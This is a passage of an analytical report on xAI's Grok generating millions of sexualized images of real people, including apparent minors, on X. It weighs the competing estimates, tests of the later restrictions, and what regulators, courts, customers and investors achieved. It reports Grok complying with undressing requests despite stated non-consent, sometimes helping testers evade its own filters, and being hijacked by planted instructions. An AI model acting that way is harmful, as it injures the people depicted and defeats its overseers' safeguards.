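The most widely cited estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. The estimate covers the 11 days from December 29 to January 8, when @grok published 4,621,335 posts with images. CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of these posts and classified them with the help of AI. It counted an image as sexualized if a person was in a sexual position, wore revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or was covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

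By that definition, 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) were sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Each sampled image stands for about 231 in the full set, so the estimated total is 3,002,712 sexualized images. The sample also contained 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, which scales up to an estimated 23,338 in the full set.

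The first figure is very precise because the sample was random, with a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, or some 31,000 images, either way. The estimate for children is rougher because it rests on only 101 cases. Sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Those ranges don't account for classification errors, which could matter more. If half of the 101 images showed young-looking adults, the estimate would fall by half, and if the analysis missed some children, it would rise. CCDH also couldn't tell whether the people shown had consented or whether the original photos were already sexualized, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued as Grok AI Allegedly Generated Over 20,000 Sexualised*. If a woman in swimwear asked @grok to change the color of the beach umbrella in her photo, the resulting image would count. So 3 million is not the number of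 victims, and 23,338 is not the number of confirmed child abuse images.

The New York Times based its figure on 525,000 images that @grok posted from January 1 to 7. One AI model identified images containing women, and another classified those images as sexual or not. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

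*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, offers a third measurement, mostly from before the surge. The nonprofit looked at how people in the images were dressed and used Google's Gemini model to estimate their ages.

| Study | Period | Images examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000, chosen at random | Sexualized men, women and children, including swimwear | 65%, or about 3.0 million |
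| New York Times | Total for December 31 to January 8 | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | Sexualized women only | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | More than 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53%, with no total |

The two totals differ by 1.2 million, partly because the Times left out men and children. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal clothing presented as women. If that share held for CCDH's 3 million images, about 2.4 million would show women, which would account for about half the difference. CCDH also covered two extra days, but they added only about 200,000 images. The rest probably comes from the Times' caution and its definition, because a model used to detect sexual content may not flag ordinary swimsuit images that CCDH counted.

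AI Forensics also found that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is about four times CCDH's 0.5%, but the results don't conflict, because AI Forensics included 18-year-olds and people in ordinary clothes.

Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. Readers who distrust CCDH because of this dispute can use the Times' lower figure, which still amounts to about 200,000 sexualized images a day.

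### The restrictions, and tests of them

xAI first limited @grok's image tools to paying users. Conger and colleagues dated this to January 8, while Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported it as in force on Friday, January 9. The number of images fell significantly. A paying user is easier to identify, which may deter some people, but anyone willing to pay could still get the images, and critics accused the company of charging for abuse. The separate Grok app remained free.

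On January 14, X announced that @grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, paying or not. X would also block users from creating such images in places where they are illegal, and xAI would do the same in the Grok app. The promise about the app therefore covered only places where local law prohibits such images.

Several news organizations tested the new limits. Conger and colleagues found that @grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced somewhat less revealing versions. The app and website continued to make sexual content in private. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American users could still make revealing images of real people in the app. When a male reporter at The Verge uploaded photos of himself, Grok removed his clothes for free in the app, in X's private chat and on the website, which didn't require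 an account (Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*).

Twenty-nine of the 101 images in CCDH's sample that appeared to show children were still up on X on January 15. Some of the others were still accessible at their own web addresses after the posts containing them were gone.

Reuters published the most thorough press test, *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), on February 3. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves or colleagues to Grok. It sometimes produced sexualized or humiliating versions even after the reporters warned it that the person did not consent or could be harmed. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused similar requests, according to dev.ua. Grok didn't produce full nudity in the test, and the Irish Examiner's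 *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported that the public @grok account was no longer posting sexualized images in the same large numbers.

By March 19, xAI had also restricted Grok Imagine on the app and website to paying subscribers. The latest available test is in Virginia's complaint of November 23, 2026, but news reports of the complaint don't say when the test was done, so it doesn't settle how well the filters work today. State investigators found that Grok enforced its rules inconsistently and sometimes helped them get around its filters. They could also upload a photo without being asked whether it showed a real person or whether that person had agreed. No court has ruled on these claims, and a state that is suing has an interest in finding failures, but Reuters had seen much the same weakness in February.

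The block on the public account mostly worked, but the limits on private use worked much less well. xAI imposed the public block within about two weeks of the surge, so it could restrict Grok when it wanted to. Private use is somewhat harder to police because Musk wants to allow what he called "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans" in the United States. To enforce that rule, a filter has to tell imaginary adults from real ones and adults from children, which is much harder than enforcing a ban on all nudity.

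### Musk's denial, and the case against the users

On January 14, Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." That could be true and still leave out most of what people were complaining about, because it addressed only nudity. CCDH's category for children covered revealing clothing and sexual poses, so all 101 of its images could fit the definition without showing a naked child. More than a week before Musk's statement, AI Forensics had reported that Grok complied with some requests to sexualize minors.

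He also argued that Grok "does not spontaneously generate images" and makes them only when users ask, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. He said Grok would refuse anything illegal, and that if "adversarial hacking" produced something unexpected, the company would fix the bug at once. X's safety team also blamed users in November 2026, saying people who tried to make such material had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The US Justice Department had sided with Musk in August, arguing that only users were to blame, according to The New Republic's *Two States Sue Elon Musk’s AI Company Over Deepfake Porn*.

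Users deserve blame, and some probably committed crimes. But Musk's comparison with uploading is weak, because someone who uploads an illegal picture to X already has it, whereas xAI's model made these pictures and xAI's own account published them. The volume is also hard to reconcile with hacking, since about half a million images a day suggests that ordinary requests usually worked. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused such requests, which shows that a developer can block them without withdrawing its product.

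xAI's own acceptable use policy already prohibited both pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualization of children. In November 2026 the company stated that explicit images of real people made without consent had "no place on X or in Grok". That has been its written position all along, but in December 2025 it released a feature that did not enforce it.

### What the safety framework left out

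xAI reissued its safety framework at the end of December 2025, just as the images were spreading. Its threshold for catastrophe was a single incident with dozens of casualties or $1 billion in damage. No single altered photo comes close to that, and adding up 3 million of them doesn't produce one catastrophic incident.

A framework for catastrophic risks can reasonably leave out common harms. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, and a document that covered every possible abuse of a chatbot might cover none of them well. Other developers' frameworks also focus on extreme risks and leave sexual images to ordinary usage rules. But somebody must have the power to enforce those rules before a feature goes live, and in December xAI seems to have had nobody who could or would enforce them.

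The August framework included a more general rule, saying that xAI trained and instructed its public models to decline requests that showed clear intent to commit crimes posing a risk of severe harm to others. A request for a sexual image of a child would seem to qualify. But the framework set no limit on how often Grok could break this rule, because the 1-in-20 limit covered only biology and chemistry. If the worker's estimate was right, Grok carried out about 18 in 20 requests to undress someone. xAI could easily have written and tested a similar limit for those requests.

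The framework also promised that employees could anonymously report failures to follow it and would be protected from retaliation. An employee worried about altered photos of adults would have struggled to use that channel, because the framework set no limit on such photos.

xAI had also counted Grok's public presence on X as a safety measure, because it let staff respond quickly. The images were public and millions of people saw them. A week passed between the xAI employee's reply to a complaint on January 1 and the first restriction on January 8. At the Times' estimate, @grok posted around 1.4 million sexualized images of women in that time.

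The June 2026 version of the framework lists events that may lead xAI to retest a model, including a new integration into xAI's systems that materially increases risk. Adding image editing to X was that kind of change. But sexual images are not among the framework's four main risks. xAI can add others, so a repeat of the December release would get a safety assessment under the framework only if someone at the company decided to add sexual images of real people to the list.

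## What regulators, courts, customers and investors have been able to change

No shareholder or director can overrule Musk, but people outside SpaceX have other kinds of power over xAI. Governments can block Grok or fine its owner, judges can order changes, Apple can remove the app from its store, and customers can switch to a competitor. Each can be judged by what it could do, what it did, and what xAI changed afterward. It is hard to prove which of them caused a change, because much of the pressure over the sexualized images came in the same two weeks of January 2026.

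### Two weeks in January

| Date in January 2026 | Pressure from outside | What X and xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, demands an explanation from X | |
| 8 or 9 | | Limit @grok's image tools to paying users |
| 9 | Ofcom's deadline | X replies |
| 10 | Indonesia blocks Grok | |
| 11 | Malaysia blocks Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 | California opens an investigation | Announce that @grok will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing |
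| 16 | California sends a cease-and-desist letter | |

California's letter came two days after the broader restrictions, according to the dates in Axios' *California orders Musk's xAI to stop allowing fake sexualized images of minors* (2026), so it can't explain them. Ofcom's action, the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks, and a great deal of bad press all came early enough to have caused them.

The Philippines blocked Grok in mid-January too. The Philippines and Malaysia restored access later that month after receiving assurances about safeguards, and Indonesia did so conditionally on February 1. These countries could act within days because they didn't need to finish a long investigation first. But a block also stops people from using Grok for homework or code, and blocking the Grok app doesn't necessarily remove @grok from X.

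SpaceX warned investors in a draft prospectus that it could lose "access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past", because of inquiries into the images, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). It was unclear whether SpaceX meant only xAI or the whole group. The difference matters because Starlink, the profitable part of SpaceX, needs permission to operate in each country. There is a precedent in Brazil, where X gave in after a judge blocked it in 2024 for refusing to comply with an order and also froze Starlink's accounts.

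Britain's government discussed a ban on X as well. City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X* reported that Sarah Rogers of the US State Department called this a "Russia-style X ban" and that Musk asked why the British government was "so fascist". A country that blocks a Musk company therefore risks a quarrel with Washington, which deters Britain more than a quarrel with an ordinary software firm would.

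### What Ofcom obtained

Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment firms to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it (Mann 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Before any fine, Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond.

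By October 2026 it had not reached that first step. It had finished gathering evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law, Ofcom said that month. But it had obtained several changes along the way:

- X closed a gap that let some accounts see age-restricted pornography without proving that their holders were adults. Ofcom then dropped that part of its investigation.
- In January, xAI restricted the separate Grok service so that people could not make or view images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.
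- xAI later stopped people with British internet addresses from making, viewing or sharing pornography with Grok's image generator.
- xAI also stopped Ani and its other companion characters from having sexually explicit conversations with British users.

Ofcom got the last three without clear power to demand them. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that Britain's Online Safety Act treats an AI image shared on X like any other post, but doesn't cover chatbots that talk only to their own user, don't search several websites and can't make pornography. Grok does search the web and could make pornography, so parts of the Act may apply to it. But Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images inside the separate Grok service. xAI may have cooperated because Ofcom was also investigating X, or because refusing would have encouraged Parliament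 to close the gap.

The restrictions were incomplete. Grok still sexualized photos in a February test by Reuters that included reporters in Britain. A rule tied to British internet addresses also doesn't protect children in other countries, such as Ireland.

Ofcom got a firmer commitment from X on terrorist and hate content. In May 2026, X agreed to review reports of such suspected content within an average of 24 hours, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. It must send Ofcom performance figures every quarter for a year. The first set met the targets, although Ofcom still doubted that X was taking down enough illegal material. Neither Ofcom nor xAI has published a comparable target for Grok, such as a maximum share of undressing requests that may succeed.

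### Europe's slower cases

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. In early January 2026, the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission opened a formal investigation later that month, which had no outcome as of December 3.

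The case may depend on whether Grok counts as part of X. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X has published three annual risk reports under the Act without assessing Grok in any of them. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a closely related system. That seems right for @grok at least, since it posts on X from an X account. If the Commission disagreed, any platform could avoid assessing a risky feature by assigning it to a sister company.

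Fines under the Act are rare. By December 2026 the Commission had made preliminary findings of a violation in 20 cases but had fined only three companies, inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reported. One was X, which it fined €120 million in December 2025 for matters unrelated to Grok, including its database of advertisements. The Commission argues that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines.

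X's earlier case supports the second point. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to repair the database and give researchers access to public data, with an independent audit whose recommendations X must carry out in full (The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*). That is a stronger remedy than anyone has obtained over Grok, though the EU's advisory board thought the plan insufficient. But the Commission opened that case in December 2023, and X has until about January 2027 to make the changes. At the same pace, the Grok case would produce results in early 2029.

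The EU has also banned AI "nudification" tools, which undress people in photos. The ban took effect in the first week of December 2026, too recently to judge its effect. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it hadn't enforced the ones it had. But a flat ban has the advantage that a regulator can test compliance in an afternoon with a few photographs, without deciding whether a company assessed its risks properly.

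Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened its own inquiry in February 2026. SpaceX cited that inquiry to investors as an example, and Reuters reported in April that investigations were continuing in Canada, Britain, Brazil, California and elsewhere. French prosecutors have gone furthest in pursuing Musk himself. They summoned him for questioning on matters including complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material, but he did not appear on April 20. They can't easily compel him to appear while he stays in the United States.

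### From state letters to state lawsuits

In a cease-and-desist letter, California's attorney general told xAI to stop creating sexual images of people who had not consented, or of anyone who appears to be under 18, and to stop "facilitating or aiding and abetting" their creation, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. The second demand addresses Musk's argument that the users are to blame, because a company can aid someone else's offense.

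At least 37 attorneys general also sent xAI a joint letter. They asked how it would make Grok incapable of producing such images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let every X user decide whether Grok may edit their content (DC Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*). Oregon and New Mexico signed the letter but evidently weren't satisfied, because both sued before the end of the year.

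Private plaintiffs moved sooner, filing a proposed class action in federal court in California in January, and on March 24 Baltimore became the largest city to sue (Stempel, 2026, *Baltimore sues Elon Musk's xAI over Grok sexual 'deepfakes'*). By late November SpaceX faced more than a dozen suits by individuals. The British lawmaker Jess Asato is suing over sexualized images of herself, and the company has replied that obviously fictitious AI content can't breach anyone's privacy (NDTV, *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*). That defense would work better for a cartoon than for a realistic picture, which harms someone because other people might believe it.

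Virginia and Oregon announced coordinated lawsuits on November 23, the first by US states over Grok's sexual deepfakes. SpaceX had told investors in October that Virginia might sue (Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). Both states rely on consumer protection law and allege that the company misled people about Grok's safety. This lets them argue about the company's own statements instead of who is responsible for each picture. But consumer protection law is an awkward fit, because the people xAI allegedly misled were its users, and a woman in an altered photo may never have used X.

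The company answered that it screens every request before Grok makes an image and every image afterward. It said it had strengthened its protections after people found ways around them, according to Gantert (2026) in *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes*. It has also sued at least two people whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material.

### New Mexico names Musk

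On December 1, 2026, New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. The complaint alleges that Grok made "dozens of pornographic and sexualized, artificial images" of people in the state, including real children (Vikram (2026), in *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images*). Virginia's complaint names only companies, not Musk.

New Mexico alleges more than a careless release. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Elon Musk y xAI por crear imágenes explícitas de niños* (2026), the state claims that xAI and Musk were warned that Grok tended to produce such material even when nobody asked for it, and that the company tried to increase this tendency when it updated the model. If New Mexico proves the first claim, Musk's statement that Grok makes these images only on request was wrong. The second would be worse, because it would mean that xAI had trained the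 behavior into Grok. The California class action similarly alleges that "Spicy" mode nearly always showed women naked from the waist up, whether or not the user had asked for nudity.

New Mexico also accuses the companies of collecting children's data, training Grok on users' photos without consent, and practicing law and medicine without a license. No judge has yet assessed any of these claims.

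Naming Musk as a defendant could matter more than the money. If the state wins an injunction that binds him, he would risk contempt of court by ordering xAI's engineers to ignore it, and his voting control of the company would not protect him. To win that injunction, the state will probably have to show what he did himself, since owning most of the votes isn't enough. His messages to engineers would be the obvious evidence, and a lawsuit, unlike a letter, can force a company to hand over such messages.

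No court is known to have ordered a change to Grok. In September the judge in the California class action refused to move the case to Texas or put it on hold. The case can continue, but the ruling did not decide anything about the images.

### The cost of the lawsuits

SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses as of December 2025. Some of it could relate to Grok's images, but the sum also covers other disputes, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. The company's first quarterly report, in August 2026, listed $354 million for losses that were "probable and reasonably estimable" (MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026)). The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that SpaceX faced less legal risk, because it may have paid some claims. Under American accounting rules, a company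 also leaves out any loss that it thinks unlikely or can't estimate, so a lawsuit that a state hadn't yet filed might well add nothing to the total.

At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX takes in $354 million in a little over two days. So the deterrent depends mostly on how courts count violations. New Mexico wants $5,000 for each willful violation, Anews reported. If a court counted one violation per image, a hundred images would cost a trivial $500,000. The state would need 70,800 violations to reach $354 million, which it could do only if the court counted something like each user the company had misled.

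A Minnesota law allows penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so the penalties for 708 violations could total as much as $354 million. xAI sued the state's attorney general in July to block the law.

Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Details Legal Fees as IPO Proceeds Without Law Chief* (2026) found no general counsel or chief legal officer in SpaceX's securities filings as of early June. A general counsel can't overrule Musk, but at most large companies that person manages legal problems like these and tells the chief executive when a planned feature is illegal.

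### Apple

Apple can remove an app from the App Store without a trial or a provisional decision. American lawmakers demanded in January that Apple and Google remove Grok and X, and Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok. Neither company removed either app at the height of the scandal, and Grok's downloads rose.

A private threat can be very effective because the developer can comply without public embarrassment. It is also the hardest kind of pressure to trace. xAI's January restrictions are consistent with a threat from Apple, but equally consistent with everything in the table above.

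X and xAI had been suing Apple since August 2025, claiming that its deal to build ChatGPT into its devices shut out rivals such as Grok. Apple therefore had a reason to hesitate before removing Grok, which would have given them useful evidence. In September 2026 they told the court they had resolved the dispute with Apple, without disclosing any terms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Drops Apple From AI Antitrust Suit, Keeps Aiming At OpenAI*.

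### Customers who stayed

The US Defense Department bought from xAI during the company's two worst scandals. In July 2025, six days after @grok praised Hitler, the department gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling it set for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On January 12, 2026, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would add Grok to its networks. In February, the department reached an agreement with xAI for classified systems.

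The Pentagon's agreement with xAI can be defended, since an analyst who asks Grok to summarize a supply report will not encounter the image feature on X, and the Pentagon can set its own system prompt. But other weaknesses would remain on any network. Planted instructions hijacked Grok 4.20 in a third of xAI's own tests, and military analysts read many documents written by adversaries. A buyer this important could have required xAI to fix this weakness, or to publish its test results, before signing. If the Pentagon set such conditions, it has not made them public.

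Ordinary customers put little pressure on xAI either. Revenue from subscriptions to Grok and X rose by $177 million in the first quarter of 2026, the quarter of the image scandal. Limiting the image tools to paying users may have contributed to the increase. Advertising sales fell by $100 million. SpaceX blamed an overhaul of its tools for advertisers, and the figures can't show whether some advertisers left because of the images.

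The AI division also depends less and less on Grok's popularity. Anthropic, a direct competitor, agreed to pay $15 billion a year to use SpaceX's data centers, nearly five times the division's total revenue in 2025.

### Government testing

The government has more influence over xAI as a tester than it has used as a buyer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements. WIRED reported that by May 2026 xAI had expanded its agreement to allow tests before public release. This is an improvement on how Grok 4 was released, but the center can't stop a release, and xAI can end the agreement.

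Musk once had some power over the testers, too. The center, previously called the AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In February 2025, when Musk was leading DOGE, Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to xAI about reports that DOGE planned to fire as many as 500 NIST employees, including most of the AI safety staff. He asked how the company was managing Musk's conflicts of interest (Blumenthal, 2025). Whatever the motive for the cuts, Musk was helping to decide how many people the government would employ to examine AI models while he owned an AI company.

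### Investors and the share offering

SpaceX's offering in June 2026 gave investors their best chance to ask for something, because the company wanted their money. On May 19, Guidelight AI Standards, the new nonprofit of Steven Adler and Page Hedley, and several other groups published a letter to prospective buyers. The signers wanted a safety plan, and they wanted to know whether xAI would keep building frontier models, given how much of its computing power it was renting to Anthropic. Hedley said the number of safety incidents at xAI was "far out of proportion to its market share". The signers did not tell investors to stay away, and wrote that xAI's record had not "foreclosed a better future for the company".

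SpaceX published its prospectus the next day, warning that "Spicy" mode and a harsher voice mode called "Unhinged" carried "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It also disclosed investigations into sexualized images of apparent minors. The letter can't be credited with these disclosures, because Reuters had seen the prospectus's warning about lost markets in a draft four weeks earlier, and securities law requires companies to list such risks.

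SpaceX described "Spicy" mode as dangerous, which made it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company had hidden the danger. It did not promise to reduce that danger by changing the feature.

On June 16, four days after SpaceX's listing, SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about what SpaceX had left out of its IPO filing. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SpaceX had not mentioned that most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March, or that Musk posted in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC argued that these facts should have raised the question of impairment, meaning whether xAI was still worth what SpaceX's accounts implied. That is a fair question about a $250 billion purchase, but SOC owned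 no SpaceX stock, and the commission declined to comment.

Buyers who think a company left something important out of its offering documents can normally sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, but only if they can trace their shares to the offering. The Council of Institutional Investors warned that SpaceX was letting early shareholders sell sooner than usual, starting with up to 20% of their restricted shares about two trading days after the second-quarter results. Once those old shares mix with the new ones, a buyer can't prove which kind she holds. SpaceX reported those results in early August, so anyone who bought later probably can't sue under Section 11.

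The stock fell after the August results because investors were concerned about higher spending without enough revenue growth, according to Fortune (2026). A safety team and longer testing also add spending without adding revenue, so this kind of pressure could easily lead xAI to spend less on safety.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The White House announced on December 3 that SpaceX, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

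This would be a reversal for xAI, since in February Musk dismissed the idea of a separate safety department. An outside auditor would also be new, because xAI had planned to audit itself.

The companies must hire auditors before the standards exist, so the auditors will start without agreed rules to check against. Much will depend on details such as whether auditors can publish their findings and whether SpaceX can replace one who finds too many problems. The deadline is not until early December, so it is too early to say whether xAI has met it.

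### Which checks changed something

| Check | Documented change at xAI or X | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia | Limits on sexualized edits of real people, with other pressure at the same time | 4 days after the first block |
| Ofcom | The same limits, then age checks on X and British limits on Grok's pornography and companions | 9 days for the first, up to 9 months for the rest |
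| European Commission | None over Grok | More than 10 months so far |
| California and the joint state letter | None that clearly followed from them | More than 10 months so far |
| Lawsuits | None ordered by a court | More than 10 months since the class action |
| Apple | None that can be traced to its reported threat | Unknown |
| Pentagon | None made public | Unknown |
| Federal testing center | Access to models before release | In place by May 2026 |
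| Investor letters | None known | About 6 months so far |
| White House accord | Safety team and outside auditor promised | Due 3 months after signing |

xAI moved fastest when a government could cut off its users or had already done so. Fines and lawsuits may yet cost it more, but they take years, and Grok 4 went through seven successors in the fourteen months after its release. Speed had a price in quality, since in mid-April NBC News still found Grok publicly producing sexualized images of actors and pop stars.

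Nearly all of these changes concern the images and text Grok will produce, often in only one country. xAI made them with filters and settings, which it can loosen as quickly as it tightened them. Only the federal tests and the accord affect how xAI decides that a model is ready, and xAI joined both voluntarily.

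## Whether one owner's command can be trusted with safety

Musk can reverse most of the changes outsiders have persuaded xAI to make. The safety of future Grok models therefore depends heavily on his judgment, and on whether anything could hold him to a promise if his judgment failed.

### What trustworthy command requires

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) describes what a project would need before anyone should rely on it to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the text in 2017, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

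One of the six dimensions is trustworthy command. Adequacy on it requires everyone in the chain of command, including every member of the final governing board, to understand how hard and dangerous alignment (getting an AI to do what its makers intend) is. The board must also accept that the technical leaders keep a way to erase the system ready, in case the board suddenly decides to publish it.

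That second demand is very unusual for a company, but nobody can take back a published model, so one ignorant decision by the person in charge could undo years of careful work by staff. MIRI gave a related reason in a 2017 strategy summary, which a colleague quotes in the comments on Yudkowsky's text. MIRI expected catastrophe if people made irreversible decisions about the long-term future under strong time pressure, so it wanted the leading project to be far enough ahead to spend substantial time on safety. It believed that no project then met all its conditions, so xAI would not be unusual in failing them.

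Musk is well aware of the danger and blunter about it than most chief executives. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that he testified in the spring of 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that he has had "extreme concerns" about AI for a long time. In February he told Patel that it would be "foolish to assume" people could control AI that had a million times their combined intelligence.

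Musk seems to know less about the work meant to reduce the danger. Asked in court about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a model card, he replied, "Why would it be a card?" xAI had published one for Grok 4.20 about three weeks earlier. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) described him as acting like an internet troll, while Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) treated the reply as an admission that he didn't know what the cards were. Jurors also heard testimony that he lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026), but that testimony came out of a bitter feud.

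The rest of the chain of command looks weaker. No standing committee of SpaceX's board has AI safety among its main duties, and nobody at xAI is known to have authority to erase or withhold a model against Musk's wishes. Yudkowsky's example about publishing a model is also relevant to xAI, which released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024. That model was too weak to be very dangerous. Releasing a model that gave real help with pathogens would be irreversible, and an engineer who refused an order to do so would be defying someone whom even the board can't fire.

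xAI has no lead to spend on safety either. It had fallen out of the leading group by autumn 2026, so every month of extra testing would put it further behind.

Yudkowsky's criterion doesn't require shared control. One owner who understood the danger thoroughly could meet it better than a board that didn't.

### The case for a single commander

When a dozen people share authority over a model, each can assume that someone else has checked it, and each can blame the others after a failure. With one person in charge, everyone knows who was responsible, and that person can act in minutes. If Grok started helping users make a nerve agent on a Saturday night, Musk could order it shut down without finding enough directors for a vote.

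Musk's freedom from investors may matter even more. If tests suggested that a finished model was deceiving its operators, and finding out for certain would take a year, the delay could cost billions of dollars. At most companies, a chief executive who accepted that cost might be replaced by someone willing to release the model, but nobody can replace Musk. He could even agree with a rival's chief executive that both companies would slow down, without needing anyone's approval.

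These are real advantages, but their value depends on how he uses them. Responsibility improves decisions mainly when the person responsible faces consequences for bad ones, and Musk can't lose his job. He can also remove a safeguard as fast as he can shut down a model. And he could drop an agreement with a rival as easily as he made it, so the rival would have less reason to trust it. A company with a slower, more formal process might be a better partner for that reason.

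There is no public evidence so far that Musk has used his freedom from shareholders to hold back a Grok model over safety. His defenders can reply that no Grok model has yet been dangerous enough to justify a long delay. That may be true of weapons risks, judging by xAI's own tests. It is a poor defense of the image editor on X, because a few weeks of testing would have been a small burden and could have prevented millions of sexualized images.

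Musk has argued that commercial pressure makes AI unsafe. Axios reported that he testified that people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. Under cross-examination, he called his for-profit companies "socially beneficial". Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked why he had not started a nonprofit since leaving OpenAI, Musk answered that he thought he had started one.

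Musk's voting control protects him from shareholders, but money can still influence him. Although he has hundreds of billions of dollars and arguably little use for more, SpaceX granted him a billion shares that depend partly on its market value, presumably because someone thought the incentive would work.

### Musk's argument that a truth-seeking AI is safe

When he was launching xAI in July 2023, Musk said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune (2023) reported the talk). He gave Patel a fuller version in February 2026, which goes roughly like this:

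1. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and Grok should adopt it.
2. An AI with false beliefs can't understand the universe, so it has to be rigorous about truth.
3. It also has to be curious about everything, including what becomes of humanity.
4. People are more interesting than rocks, so a curious AI would want humanity to continue.

Musk also warned that making an AI say things it doesn't believe could make it "go insane". His example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In his reading, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep them from knowing what it was, so it decided to kill them and take their bodies there.

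Patel objected to the second step by pointing out that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered new physics. Seeking the truth in their own subject did not make them safe people to give more power. Musk answered that a scientist stuck inside a bad system will do physics within it, and mentioned the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. This reply somewhat supports Patel's objection, because von Braun's accurate beliefs about rockets did not stop him from building them for the Nazis.

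The fourth step also has a gap, because a powerful AI would be choosing between people and everything else it could make, and people could be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than those alternatives. Musk replied that wiping out humanity would free up only enough material for a few more identical robots, and the AI would lose everything it could learn from people. Zvi pointed out that an AI that wanted variety could make its robots different from one another. He also noted that the question "where will humanity go?" is easiest to answer if humanity no longer exists. Even if the AI kept people because it found them interesting, they might not enjoy the life it arranged for them.

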